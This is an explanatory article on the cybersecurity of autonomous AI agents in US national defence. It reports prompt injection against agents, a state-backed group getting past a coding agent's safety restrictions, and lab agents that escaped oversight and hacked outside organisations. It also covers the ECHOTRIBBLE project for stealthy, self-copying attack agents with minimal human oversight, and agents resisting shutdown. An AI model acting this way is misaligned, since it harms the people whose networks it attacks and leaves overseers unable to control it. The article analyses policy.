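# Cybersecurity of autonomous AI systems in national defence

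## AI agents, attack surfaces and cyber operations

The cybersecurity of autonomous AI systems in national defence covers both protecting the AI systems that armed forces and governments run and defending networks against the AI systems that other states use to break into them. An autonomous AI system is any system, digital or physical, in which an AI model selects and carries out actions. Examples include drones that steer themselves and AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a database or an email account, that plans and takes actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step.

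Agents have spread quickly through the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has rebranded as the Department of War. Williams reported in *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents* that staff had built more than 100,000 agents on unclassified networks, where they handle about 25,000 sessions a day. Nearly 200 agentic bots already run autonomously at the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which buys and distributes supplies for the US forces, according to its chief information officer (cited in Konkel, 2026, *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*). Agents are also moving closer to combat. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* describes a June 2026 project that will connect agents with commanders under human supervision, starting with military decision-making and predictive targeting.

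The danger from AI agents depends more on what they can read and change than on how many there are. An agent that drafts minutes, for example, gives an attacker very little.

### A logistics agent, step by step

US Transportation Command (Transcom) moves troops and cargo for all the US combatant commands. During Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, Transcom's leaders put data scientists on the operations floor alongside military staff. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, described one result, a tool that read State Department cables sent to the command and summarised those relevant to its work, such as cables on overflight restrictions. The team then combined the tool with data on aircraft movements and cargo. Each morning the commander could ask what had happened in the last 24 hours and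 get a summary in about 15 seconds, a task that used to take four or five people hours. These figures come from Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, and measure speed, not accuracy.

That tool reads and reports. Suppose a successor could also book cargo space and email suppliers. An officer gives it the goal of getting forty pallets of generator parts to an airfield by Friday.

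1. **Read.** Software around the model assembles one long text, the context. It holds the operators' standing instructions, the officer's request and any notes stored from earlier work.
2. **Plan.** The model breaks the goal into steps: locate the pallets, find a flight, check that the aircraft may cross the countries on its route.
3. **Call a tool.** The model cannot open a database by itself. It produces a piece of text in an agreed format, which names a tool and fills in the details, and an ordinary program runs the command.
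4. **Read the result.** The program adds the answer to the context: Thursday's flight is full.
5. **Repeat.** With the longer context the model revises the plan. It finds a flight on Wednesday, reads a cable about a closed airspace, picks another route, books it and emails the supplier an earlier collection time.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, divide the same cycle into planning, selecting a tool, executing and updating state. The cycle repeats until the system meets the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue. The R Street Institute's *The Rise of AI Agents* describes the same process by component instead of by step, dividing it into perception, reasoning, action and memory.

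Both the logistics agent and the scripted programs that DLA staff also build may be called "bots", but they differ in an important way. Skelton (2026), in *Bot boost*, described the scripted bots as software-coded programs for routine, time-consuming processes. An engineer can read a script in advance and list everything it might do, but nobody can do that for the logistics agent, because its next step depends on what it has just read. Atir (2025), in *The Rise of Agentic AI*, lists this ability to make and revise plans as one of four characteristics of an agentic system, along with complex goals in open environments, direct effects on the world, and the capacity to keep running without further human input.

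The officer's order, the cable and a supplier's email all enter the model's context as text, one after the other. This allows prompt injection, in which text or other input makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

### Attack surface, trust boundaries and vulnerabilities

An attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can put something into a system, take something out of it or change what it does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a similar definition in its glossary entry *attack surface*. For the logistics agent, these points include the cables, the suppliers' emails, the flight database, the stored notes, the software components from outside firms and the accounts of the staff who run it. They also include outgoing channels, since an agent that can send email could use it to send secrets. Giving the agent an email tool therefore enlarged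 its attack surface, even if the programmers made no mistakes.

A trust boundary is the line in a system where data or commands pass from a less trusted source to a more trusted part. Microsoft's guide for engineers, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, gives the border between the public internet and a private network as one example. When a call crosses a trust boundary, the system often needs to check who the caller is and whether they have permission, and it may have to validate the data the call carries.

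Two of the logistics agent's boundaries deserve particular attention. Outside text crosses the first when a supplier's email enters the model's context. The second lies between the model and its tools, where generated text turns into a real booking. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise engineers to treat the model here as an "untrusted code generator" and to check its output before anything executes it. They also list the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) among the parts that the operator must protect above all. The output needs checking even when the weights are secure, because a model that nobody has tampered with can still produce a harmful command after reading a misleading email.

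A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use. *Vulnerability*, a page from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, describes it as any set of conditions that allows someone to violate a security policy. Programming errors can create one, but so can design decisions, poor configuration and unexpected interactions between systems. If the logistics agent can cancel medical evacuation flights because someone copied its permissions from an administrator's account, that is a vulnerability even though the code contains no mistake.

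An exploit is a method or program for using a vulnerability in an attack, and a patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a software vulnerability for which no fix exists when an attacker first exploits it, usually because those responsible for fixing it do not know about it. TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)* notes that a zero-day becomes an "n-day" once it is public. Attackers can still exploit an n-day after a patch is released, because the patch protects only the machines where it is installed.

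Least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs, limits the damage when an agent goes wrong. NIST's definition of *least privilege* expressly includes processes that act on behalf of users. The summarising tool at Transcom needs to read cargo data but not to alter them. The rule is harder to apply to the extended agent because the model chooses the steps, and the operator has to guess beforehand what access the task will need.

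Another difficulty is that permissions set file by file do not control what an AI system can infer from the files together. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* recounts a hypothetical from Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the security vendor Broadcom, in which an AI system has authorised access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments. When asked which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the system produces a list of military weak points that no single source document contained. Lee has a commercial interest in the subject, but his reasoning does not depend on the products he sells.

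### How an intrusion unfolds, and what states want from it

An intrusion into a network usually has several stages. In reconnaissance, the attacker learns what software an organisation uses, who works there and which suppliers it depends on. The attacker then gets in, perhaps with a stolen password, a deceptive email or an exploit against a machine that faces the internet. The first machine seldom holds what the attacker came for, so the attacker next moves from machine to machine, collecting passwords and wider permissions (lateral movement). Finally, the attacker copies data out, deletes or encrypts it, or stops a service. Quietly changing delivery dates in a logistics system could do more harm than wiping it, since staff would notice an empty database at once.

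A defender who catches an intruder at any stage before the last can still prevent most of the damage. Agents worry security engineers partly because they can give defenders fewer chances to do this. The logistics agent already has access to the bookings, the cables and the mail, so an attacker who controls it can skip much of the movement between machines.

States run such operations with three broad aims. Espionage is the theft of information, usually in the hope that the victim never notices. Sabotage disrupts or destroys something, and it can have physical effects through operational technology, the computers that control physical processes in places such as power stations and waterworks. In preparation for war, a state gains access to a rival's networks in peacetime and keeps it, so that it can cut power or delay troop movements if fighting starts. The early stages of all three can look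 identical, so a defender who discovers an intruder in a port's network may be unable to tell whether the intruder came to read the shipping schedules or to halt the cranes one day.

### AI as attacker, defender and target

Discussions of AI and cybersecurity often run together three different things.

An agentic offensive framework is software that uses language models to automate several stages of a cyberattack. Developers can try it out on a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks and defences. Defenders can use the same skills, because a flaw found by an AI agent can be reported as well as exploited. The R Street Institute cites a claim by two Google teams, Project Zero and DeepMind, that in late 2024 their AI agent was the first to find an exploitable zero-day of a certain kind in widely used software. AI attacks can also occur without a hostile state behind them. The Vanguard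 USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* mentions incidents in which agents from leading AI laboratories escaped human oversight and hacked outside organisations.

AI can also defend networks. DefenseScoop reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) that US Army Cyber Command has planned an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, including network analysts. According to The Vanguard USA, the agents have worked on the Army's part of the defence network after training in a sandbox (a closed test environment), and human operators check what they do there. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that none had strayed so far and credited the command's "tight framework". This is encouraging but weak evidence, because agents with few permissions have few chances to stray, and the command plans to loosen the guardrails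 step by step. A separate Army effort, Project Griffin, aims to produce agents that respond to threats before a human can. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, described its planning assumption as thousands of autonomous attacks arriving at once, but gave no count of attacks observed.

And AI can be the target. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish five kinds of attacker, each of whom could find a way to the logistics agent:

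- an outsider who sends it messages
- someone who controls material it reads, such as a supplier's invoice
- someone who tampers with the model or an add-on before Transcom installs it
- an insider who alters its standing instructions
- an intruder who has taken over a service on which it relies, such as the mail system

The prize may be the data, the passwords and keys the agent holds, the machine it runs on, or control of its behaviour.

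One system can fill more than one of these roles. If a defensive agent can disconnect computers that show signs of infection, an attacker who manipulates it can disconnect healthy ones. Evidence about one role therefore transfers poorly to another. For example, an agent's skill at finding software flaws does not prove that it resists manipulation.

### Deterrence and the civilian networks behind the armed forces

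Deterrence means discouraging an attack before it happens. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, which works only if the victim can identify the attacker and strike back, and the attacker believes the victim will do so. Deterrence by denial makes an attack too unlikely to succeed to be worth attempting. Denial works even against an attacker nobody can identify, but it is expensive, because the defender may have to protect thousands of systems against an attacker who needs only one. The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to cancel an attacker's spending. Some defences try to shift that cost to the attacker. Pugh described a planned Army project that would lure attacking agents away from the most valuable systems so that they use up their tokens, the units of text a model processes, on decoys.

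Armed forces that guard only military networks cannot rely on denial, because they also depend on private suppliers, power companies and telecoms operators. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) puts the supply-chain activity that the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) supports at $55 billion to $60 billion a year, and quotes the agency's chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, as saying that some weapon parts take two to five years to procure and deliver. If an attack stops the factory that makes such a part, the forces cannot quickly buy it elsewhere. Adversaries already target the industrial base as well as government systems, according to GovCIO's *DLA CIO*, and Roberts named contracts as the first line of defence. Procurement rules let the agency require main contractors to ensure that their subcontractors meet federal security standards, but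 such contracts do not cover the power companies and telephone networks on which the subcontractors depend.

Every state that adopts AI agents must divide limited money and specialists between agents that attack and defensive infrastructure, meaning the systems, staff and routines it uses to find and fix weaknesses, limit exposure, detect intrusions, restore services and protect its own AI models. It must also decide how much its agents may do without human approval. Eubank called this an open question for the Army: "are we as humans ready to let the agent actually take action?" Views differ on which of these issues should come first, and especially on whether a state can keep an advantage in AI-driven attack while its own networks and agents remain easy to break into.

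## The case for fielding offensive AI agents first

Those who want to field offensive agents first argue that attackers who use AI already move faster than people can respond. They add that rival states will build attacking agents whatever the United States does, and that a large open society can never secure every network it depends on. On this view, a state becomes safer by acting quickly, disrupting attackers in their own networks and threatening to retaliate. Most of the US officials who make this case also run defensive programmes, so the dispute is about which to prioritise.

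### Why speed seems to favour the attacker

Emilio Iasiello, a cyber intelligence analyst, made the argument about speed in OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment*. He began with Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic that can find software vulnerabilities by itself. An intelligence agency with a list of such flaws can pick one and start work on an exploit, while a company with the same list has to decide which flaws matter, test each patch and install it without interrupting its services. AI speeds up the search for both, but the company's remaining work still depends on staff, budgets and old equipment. Iasiello's argument was more a forecast that states will favour attack than advice to do so.

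Agents could also relieve a shortage of skilled people. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, found that Russian cyber operations against Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the invasion, once the operators had used up their initial technical resources. The article predicts that one autonomous system might eventually do the work of a whole hacking organisation, with many copies attacking an entire sector at once, and describes this as both a danger and a military opportunity.

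Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) make the most developed academic version of this argument in *The End of the Gray Zone?*. They concede that cyberattacks have mostly disappointed as weapons, because the power outages they cause are temporary and commanders struggle to time the effects to match operations on the ground. In their view, a strategic cyber weapon needs speed, intensity (effects serious enough to threaten a nation's vital interests) and control, which includes being able to use the weapon repeatedly. The scholar Lennart Maschmeyer has argued that these properties work against each other. For example, an attacker who moves quickly has less time to study the target and so is less able to predict what the attack will do.

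Bahrami and colleagues reply that these limits come from human operators, not from cyberspace itself. Analysts can develop only so many targets, and a team can sustain only so many campaigns. If agents remove those limits, the outcome depends on how fast attacks come relative to how fast defenders recover. For example, if engineers need six hours to restore a power grid and an attacker can disable it every five, the power stays off even though each outage is reversible.

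The reasoning is sound, but the example assumes that the attacker can keep finding ways back in, which is the point in dispute. Two of the five authors work at Dreadnode, a company that builds offensive agents. The authors call for compulsory security baselines for private companies as well as more aggressive offensive testing. That fits their ratio, since a country that restores services faster is harder to coerce.

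The claim that rivals will build such agents anyway has wide support. Pugh, the Army's cyber adviser, argued in October 2026 that bad actors may use AI to do harm whatever rules the United States adopts. "We can't shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears," he said, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*. The Just Security article calls for guardrails but also says a ban is unlikely to work, because attempts at cyber arms control have made little progress.

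### Persistent engagement

US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in foreign networks, adopted a doctrine called persistent engagement in 2018. The doctrine holds that states are always in contact because their networks connect, and that most hostile operations are too small to justify an armed response but add up over time. Threatening to retaliate after a major attack does little to stop a rival that steals a few designs every week. By this reasoning, Cyber Command should operate continuously, including inside foreign networks, where it can study a rival's tools, break up operations before they reach the United States and force the rival to spend effort protecting itself. The Pentagon called this activity outside its own networks "defend forward". Supporters also expect rivals to learn from repeated encounters which actions will meet resistance, even without a treaty.

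Lori Reynolds, a retired lieutenant general who led the Marine Corps' cyber forces, said in April 2026 that AI would probably strain persistent engagement, a doctrine designed for a small number of sophisticated adversaries. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) quotes her as calling the doctrine "insufficient by itself". She did not want to abandon it, and said US forces should "constantly be sparring as far away from our territory as we can". She also wanted them to "learn to fight hurt", which depends on the resilience of their own systems.

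Supporters of offensive agents can answer that a command that can copy its AI operators can take on many more adversaries, but those adversaries can do the same.

The case for offensive agents also relies on both persistent engagement and the threat of retaliation, which are in some tension. Continuous disruption works best in secret, while deterrence by punishment requires a rival to know that a capability exists and to fear it. But a rival that learns how a cyber weapon works can patch the vulnerability it exploits. Bahrami and colleagues call this the signalling paradox. They also cite the Pentagon's 2023 cyber strategy, in which the department conceded that cyber capabilities held in reserve or used in isolation have little deterrent effect. Disruption at the source is therefore a stronger argument for offensive agents than the threat of retaliation.

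### What China is building

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese government hacking group, is this view's best example of a rival that defences have failed to keep out. McLaughlin (2026), in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*, reports that Volt Typhoon seeks hidden access to US government, defence and telecommunications networks, and to water, rail and aviation systems. US officials say China could use such access to slow a military response by cutting power or closing ports.

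According to Michael Horka, an analyst at the telecoms company Lumen, the group hides by building a new route for each operation through as many as six virtual networks and hijacked devices, such as routers. It also exploits previously undiscovered vulnerabilities. His team, which calls the method Silent Train, eventually found a pattern that it could detect.

McLaughlin's account, which does not involve AI agents, only partly supports the case for offence. It shows that a determined state can get into civilian networks and stay there. But it also shows that "the source" is hard to find, because the machines nearest the victim may belong to people who do not know that a Chinese group is using them.

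There is more direct evidence of Chinese interest in agents. In November 2025 Anthropic assessed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had bypassed the safety restrictions of its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Just Security, the group used the agent against roughly thirty targets and automated 80 to 90 percent of the operation. The hackers chose an American product even though the company that runs it could discover them. The case therefore shows that Chinese operators are willing to use agents, but provides little evidence of what China can build itself.

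The clearest public example of Chinese-built systems comes from the cybersecurity company 360 Security Technology. According to OODA Loop, 360 presented Tulongfeng, which searches for vulnerabilities, alongside Yitianzhen, which automates cyber defence and incident response. The company's founder called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and warned of "one-way transparency", in which US organizations could find weaknesses in Chinese networks while China had no equivalent tool. His argument is similar to Pugh's, with the roles of the US and China reversed.

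360 claims that its AI has found more than 3,400 vulnerabilities and that Chinese authorities have validated over 100 of them. Nobody outside China appears to have confirmed either number, and the company has reason to choose impressive figures when announcing a product. Running an attack also takes much more than finding a flaw. These claims don't establish that China's armed forces have fielded autonomous attack agents, but they do make it reasonable to expect an attempt.

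### What the United States is building

On 12 January 2026 the Pentagon launched its AI Acceleration Strategy, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "'AI-first' warfighting force". The strategy has seven flagship projects, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*. One of them, Agent Network, covers battle management from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, defended the pace by saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era". Agent Network is part of the same effort to hand faster decisions to machines, though it is not specifically a cyberattack project.

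President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America, which followed on 6 March, commits the government to rapidly adopting agentic AI in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption". An article in Just Security interprets "disruption" to mean that agents have become instruments of attack as well as protection. The sentence supports that reading, but it names defence first. Army officials also cite the strategy as grounds for Project Griffin, their defensive pilot.

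Cyber Command first received dedicated AI funding in 2026. Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, its chief AI officer, told Axios that the command was building infrastructure to let operators switch between models from any vendor, even "an open-source made-in-China model". He also stated the offensive outlook plainly, saying that the point of the military is at some scale "to be less secure and a little bit more dangerous".

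Mail.ru's *FT*, a Russian summary of a Financial Times story, describes Pentagon plans for AI tools that would automatically scout power grids, utilities and sensitive networks in China and other rival states. In a conflict, US forces could use any weaknesses the tools had found to get further into these systems or disrupt the infrastructure. Some of this work may resemble what US officials accuse the hacking group Volt Typhoon of doing.

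Interest in automating such decisions predates today's agents. The Center for Public Integrity described a US system, IKE, that could estimate a planned cyberattack's percentage chance of success. If the chance was high, commanders might let the system proceed without further human intervention, though they were not yet doing so.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

The most detailed public evidence of an offensive agent programme concerns ECHOTRIBBLE, a US Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER) project officially named the Agentic C2 (command and control) Framework Tool. Sam Biddle described it in The Intercept on 19 October 2026, using documents that the Army had circulated to potential contractors. The programme was never entirely secret, although Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* calls the documents leaked. The Army had posted a notice on SAM.gov, the US government's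 contracting website, on 16 July inviting companies to submit papers. The Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), the non-profit that manages the project with the Army, has a page about it.

As Help Net Security relays the documents and the project page, the Army wants an agent that can:

- move stealthily through cloud systems, contested networks and air-gapped networks (those cut off from the internet)
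- identify and "neutralize" targets, which means disabling them temporarily or permanently, or deleting them
- start from triggers that operators set in advance, which determine what and where it attacks
- report back as little as possible and hide any transmissions it must make
- destroy itself when it has finished, ideally before the victim notices

Contractors learned from a question-and-answer document that the missions would be mainly offensive. In an example presented at a vendor event on 24 June, someone loads ECHOTRIBBLE onto a laptop. ECHOTRIBBLE finds other possible targets on the same network on its own, then makes copies of itself suited to an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows 11 PC.

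Computer worms have copied themselves between machines for decades, but a conventional worm follows rules its programmer wrote, so an analyst with the code can work out where it will spread. ECHOTRIBBLE would choose its own route and, according to CFIC's project page, "must operate with minimal human oversight".

The project is still at an early stage. Tom's Hardware reports that companies submitted 65 papers, that the Army chose five for an assessment event on 6 to 8 October, and that funding and prototype contracts were still to come. KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE*, drawing on Gizmodo, reports that the Army had already selected one candidate on 8 October for a future contract. Nobody has shown publicly that a working tool exists, so the documents show what the Army wants but don't establish that agents can do it. ARCYBER did not respond to Biddle's questions, including those about preventing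 unintended damage.

### Can the agents be kept on target?

Experts who spoke to The Intercept objected mainly to the loss of control. Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security company Abundant, accepted that an agent might well hit its target, but asked "what path will it take?" If an adversary runs its attacks from a computer it has hijacked at a US water utility, an agent sent after the adversary might take down the utility too. Horka found that Volt Typhoon routinely routes its operations through other people's devices, so this risk is more than theoretical.

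William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the RAND Corporation, compared the agents with young Marines. The Marine Corps trusts a 19-year-old corporal with live ammunition partly because the corporal knows enough about the world to recognise an order or opportunity he should refuse. Marcellino said current public AI technology lacks this knowledge. Geekweek's *USA chce AI do cyberataków na wrogów* reports that David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, called it extremely dangerous to build autonomous systems for neutralising threats, given the known limits of current methods. Both men could cite recent incidents in which AI laboratories' own agents hacked outside organisations.

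Officials have given general assurances, but none specifically about ECHOTRIBBLE. Novotny told Axios in April that Cyber Command would never unleash a tool with no human in the loop. He said existing military rules already cover civilian targets, so a team training a model to hack a whole country would know about the hospitals and schools beforehand and test whether the model avoided them. Eubank, ARCYBER's commander, said on 12 October that all the command's work with agents had a human in the loop "right now". DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* quotes him as saying two months earlier that no agent was yet allowed to assume risk on its own behalf.

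These assurances describe present practice, which the Army may change. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that, after a wargame about a Pacific conflict, the Army was considering giving its defensive agents more autonomy, especially in wartime.

They are also hard to reconcile with what the Army has asked contractors for. An agent inside an air-gapped network, under instructions to stay silent, cannot ask an officer for permission. Humans would have to exercise almost all their control before launch, by choosing the agent's triggers and running tests of the kind Novotny described. Such tests can reveal a good deal, but the Army cannot build an exact copy of an enemy network it has never fully seen, and an agent that behaves well on the copy may encounter different conditions on the real network.

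Control also matters for escalation. The Just Security article notes that decades of cyber operations between rival states have rarely escalated seriously, in part because human operators could pause, redirect or abort them. It warns that an agent might spread beyond its intended scope, or that a nuclear-armed state might mistake the agent's activity for an attack on its nuclear command systems.

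### Can attack stand in for defence?

Even if agents were perfectly obedient, putting offence first would be justified only if attacking rivals made a country's own networks noticeably safer. To achieve this, disruption must make a rival lose more than it spends on recovering. That is plausible when its attacks depend on a few dozen experts and on tools that took months to develop, but less so when the attacker is software, because a rival that loses an agent on one server can start another copy elsewhere.

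Deterring attackers by threatening retaliation is also difficult. The victim has to identify the attacker, and Volt Typhoon routes its attacks indirectly to prevent this. The attacker must also have something to lose. China has power grids and ports that could be hit in return, but a criminal gang has very little to threaten, and the Just Security article predicts that mid-tier gangs will eventually acquire skills that only elite state hackers have today.

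ECHOTRIBBLE's stealth would help with disruption more than with deterrence. If an agent erases itself and the victim blames a hardware fault, nobody has received a warning. The Army might also struggle to tell whether the attack had worked. Bahrami and colleagues argue that decisive cyber operations require precise assessments of the damage, and an agent that reports almost nothing makes such assessments harder.

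The agents would also need protection. In DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, an Army official seeking help with defensive agents warned that if adversaries attacked vulnerable agents, "now we're exposed".

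## The case for defences first, and the case for limits on autonomy

Two other groups oppose putting attack first. Supporters of defences first think offensive AI gives a state little lasting advantage while its own networks are easy to break into, so they would spend the next dollar on protection. Supporters of limits on autonomy worry that even a state with excellent defences could lose control of an AI agent it had built, so they want to restrict what such agents may do and who can obtain them.

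### The fragility argument

The case for defences first rests on the claim that offensive capability is fragile. It has five premises:

1. A state that depends heavily on digital systems gives its rivals more to hit in return.
2. A state that fears this reply cannot credibly threaten to use its offensive tools.
3. Rivals steal offensive tools and AI models, pick up leaked copies or build their own equivalents.
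4. Defenders can deceive attacking agents or turn them against their owners.
5. Offensive programmes run on the same exposed software, suppliers and data centres as everything else.

Richard Clarke, a former White House cybersecurity official, argued for putting defences first long before anyone built today's AI agents. *U.S. especially vulnerable to cyberattacks*, a column in the Lawrence Journal-World, quoted him as saying that the United States was "far more vulnerable to cyberwar than Russia or China". The column attributed this to the country's dependence on computer networks, which it relied on more than any other nation did. A year later, Clarke told a conference that he would advise a president not to attack other states, and he named Russia, China, Iran and North Korea among those able to retaliate against American networks (AP, 2011).

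Rivals may be able to match a tool without stealing it. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 strategy from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says most assessments suggest that China either already has new AI models that can find unknown software flaws or will have them in slightly less than a year. Even if nobody copies them, many cyber weapons work only once because the victim then fixes the flaw, as Friedemann explains in a review of *Cyber War* (2010) by Clarke and Robert Knake.

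The fourth premise follows from the fact that an attacking agent has to read the files and messages it finds on the victim's network, and the victim can plant false ones. CSIS describes attackers who already use cleverly phrased prompts to turn defensive AI against its owner. Similar prompts should sometimes work on an attacking agent, although the defender may have only a few minutes to find wording that works.

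Friedemann notes that the US armed forces use the same internet networks and software as everyone else. An intruder who reached the right data centre could copy, corrupt or switch off an offensive agent before its owner launched it.

These premises support the conclusion in different ways. The first two make threats less credible. Suppose the United States threatens to shut down a rival's ports unless it lifts a blockade. If the rival can respond by cutting the power to ten American cities, it has good reason to doubt the threat. Theft and imitation (premise 3) make any lead temporary. Deception and exposed suppliers (premises 4 and 5) mean that the weapon may fail when it is used.

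The argument therefore holds even if several of its premises are false. If attacking agents are hard to deceive, their owners still have the other problems. If presidents are less cautious than Clarke expected, the retaliation will still do damage. The smallest set of premises that supports the argument is dependence (premise 1) together with theft and imitation (premise 3). Once both sides have similar tools, the more dependent state loses more from each exchange, and its past spending on defence keeps its value while its past spending on offence does not. Without premise 3, a state might hold a lasting lead and use it to disrupt attacks at their source, as supporters of persistent engagement hope. Premise 5 alone would justify protecting the laboratories and data centres behind the offensive programme, but not a rural water utility.

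All versions also depend on the assumption, missing from the list, that spending on defence buys real protection. If a determined intruder gets in regardless, a country's vulnerability is a reason to avoid conflict, as Clarke advised, but not to spend more on defence.

The premises about retaliation also apply much more to open threats of a major attack than to secret operations. A Cato Institute paper that argues for restraint in cyber offence describes US operations against North Korea's missile programme. Fear of retaliation did not prevent these operations, which demonstrated American capability without causing escalation but failed to halt the weapons programme. The paper advised concentrating on making US systems less vulnerable and sharing intelligence with allies.

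### Why Clarke and Knake ranked the United States below North Korea

Clarke and Knake gave the best-known worked example of this reasoning in *Cyber War*. They scored states on offence, defence and lack of dependence on networks, then added the scores. A state scored high on the last measure if little would stop working when its networks failed.

Clarke ranked North Korea first, judging its attacking capabilities modest but its defences formidable, according to Foreign Policy's *Cyber Fail*. The United States probably had the best offensive capabilities in the world, but Clarke's book argues that they "cannot make up for the weaknesses in our defensive position", as quoted in LinuxSecurity's *Is the US the nation most vulnerable to cyberattack*.

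| Measure | United States | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | Probably the world's best | Modest |
| Defence | Weak | Formidable |
| Lack of dependence | Very low | Very high |
| Combined ranking | Below North Korea | First |

The result depends heavily on how much each measure counts. Suppose the United States leads North Korea by six points on offence and trails it by six on each of the other two measures. These gaps are illustrative, not the book's own scores.

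| Weight on offence | Weight on defence | Weight on lack of dependence | US total minus North Korean total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | +6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −12 |

If the gaps are equal, the United States ranks higher only when offence gets more than half of the total weight. The appropriate weight depends on the purpose of the ranking. Someone comparing how well the countries steal secrets might well give offence that much weight, but someone asking which country would suffer less in an all-out exchange would be unlikely to.

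Later, broader rankings reversed the order and put the United States ahead of North Korea. In 2021, the International Institute for Strategic Studies assessed states in seven categories and placed the United States alone in its top tier and North Korea in the third, according to C4ISRNET's *Who can match the US as a cyber superpower* (2021). In a 2020 Harvard index, the United States led in four of seven categories, including destroying an adversary's infrastructure and collecting foreign intelligence, while China led in defence. North Korea ranked in the middle on most measures, according to The Record's *Harvard researchers say these countries have the greatest cybersecurity skills*. The Harvard researchers warned that "there is no single measure of cyber power", in a summary reproduced in Schneier's *Ranking National Cyber Power* (2020).

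These indices measure something different from Clarke and Knake's scoring, so they don't refute it. The scoring shows that a country can have superb attackers and still be badly placed in a war. But it can't show that North Korea would win such a war, and it gives a poor country a higher score for having little to lose. Adding the scores also assumes that a point of offence can replace a point of defence, which supporters of offence and defence disagree about.

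The ranking is also a poor guide to policy, since no rich country would disconnect its hospitals and banks to score better. An article on The Republic of Agora (2025) similarly argues that a democracy committed to free speech cannot isolate its domestic internet, as China, Iran and Russia have tried to do. It recommends learning from Ukraine instead. Russia has repeatedly attacked Ukraine's power grid, banks and communications with limited success, which the article credits largely to defences that Ukraine had built over a decade. Bateman's finding that Russian operations soon became cruder suggests that the attackers' own weaknesses also contributed.

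### What supporters of defence would do

Clarke wanted to defend only some systems, starting with the electric power grid and the internet service providers, which can see all the traffic and could, with some help, identify and stop attacks. According to the Belfer Center, his second step was cyber arms control, beginning with a multinational risk reduction centre and an agreement that each signatory would prevent attacks from within its borders. The book's "defensive triad" consisted of the internet backbone, the grid and the Defense Department's own networks.

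These ideas met political opposition. In Friedemann's account of the book, the right opposed government rules for private utilities and railways, while the left feared that scanning internet traffic for malware would violate privacy. Software companies also resisted security regulation. So the weakness Clarke described was partly a political choice, and better technology alone would not have removed it.

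CSIS makes the most detailed current case for urgency, and it relies mainly on the premise that rivals will soon match American models. If they will, the months before they do are a chance to find and fix flaws with the same tools that attackers will later use. CSIS wants every organisation that uses enterprise software to harden its defences, ideally within a few months. Its main proposals are:

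- Congress should require organisations to look for vulnerabilities and patch them, or at least give them strong incentives to do so.
- Congress should also pay for work by those who cannot afford it, such as volunteer software projects, small businesses and local utilities.
- The federal government should set minimum security requirements for the software it buys, and apply them to its contractors as well, starting six months after it has agreed the criteria.
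- A new federally funded research centre should collect data on successful attacks, so that defenders can spot similar ones and decide what to patch first.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 has already given the Treasury Department the lead in a voluntary clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The United States divides its critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, and no single agency is responsible for hardening them all.

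CSIS acknowledges that the strongest results for AI-enabled defence still come from controlled tests and pilot projects, and that attackers may move faster than defenders during the transition. Some experts have also warned that AI introduces new vulnerabilities in more than 10 percent of the code it writes, so defenders who use it to write patches will have to check them.

A state could adopt this programme and still keep its offensive agents. But CSIS shares some of the worries of those who want to limit autonomy. It supports a 30-day government review before companies release powerful new models. The review would test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, and whether it resists shutdown or copies itself to other servers.

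### Dubber and Lazar on agents that resist containment

An armed drone that escapes its operators' control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software needs neither. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue from this difference that fully autonomous cyber agents could cause a catastrophe without superhuman intelligence.

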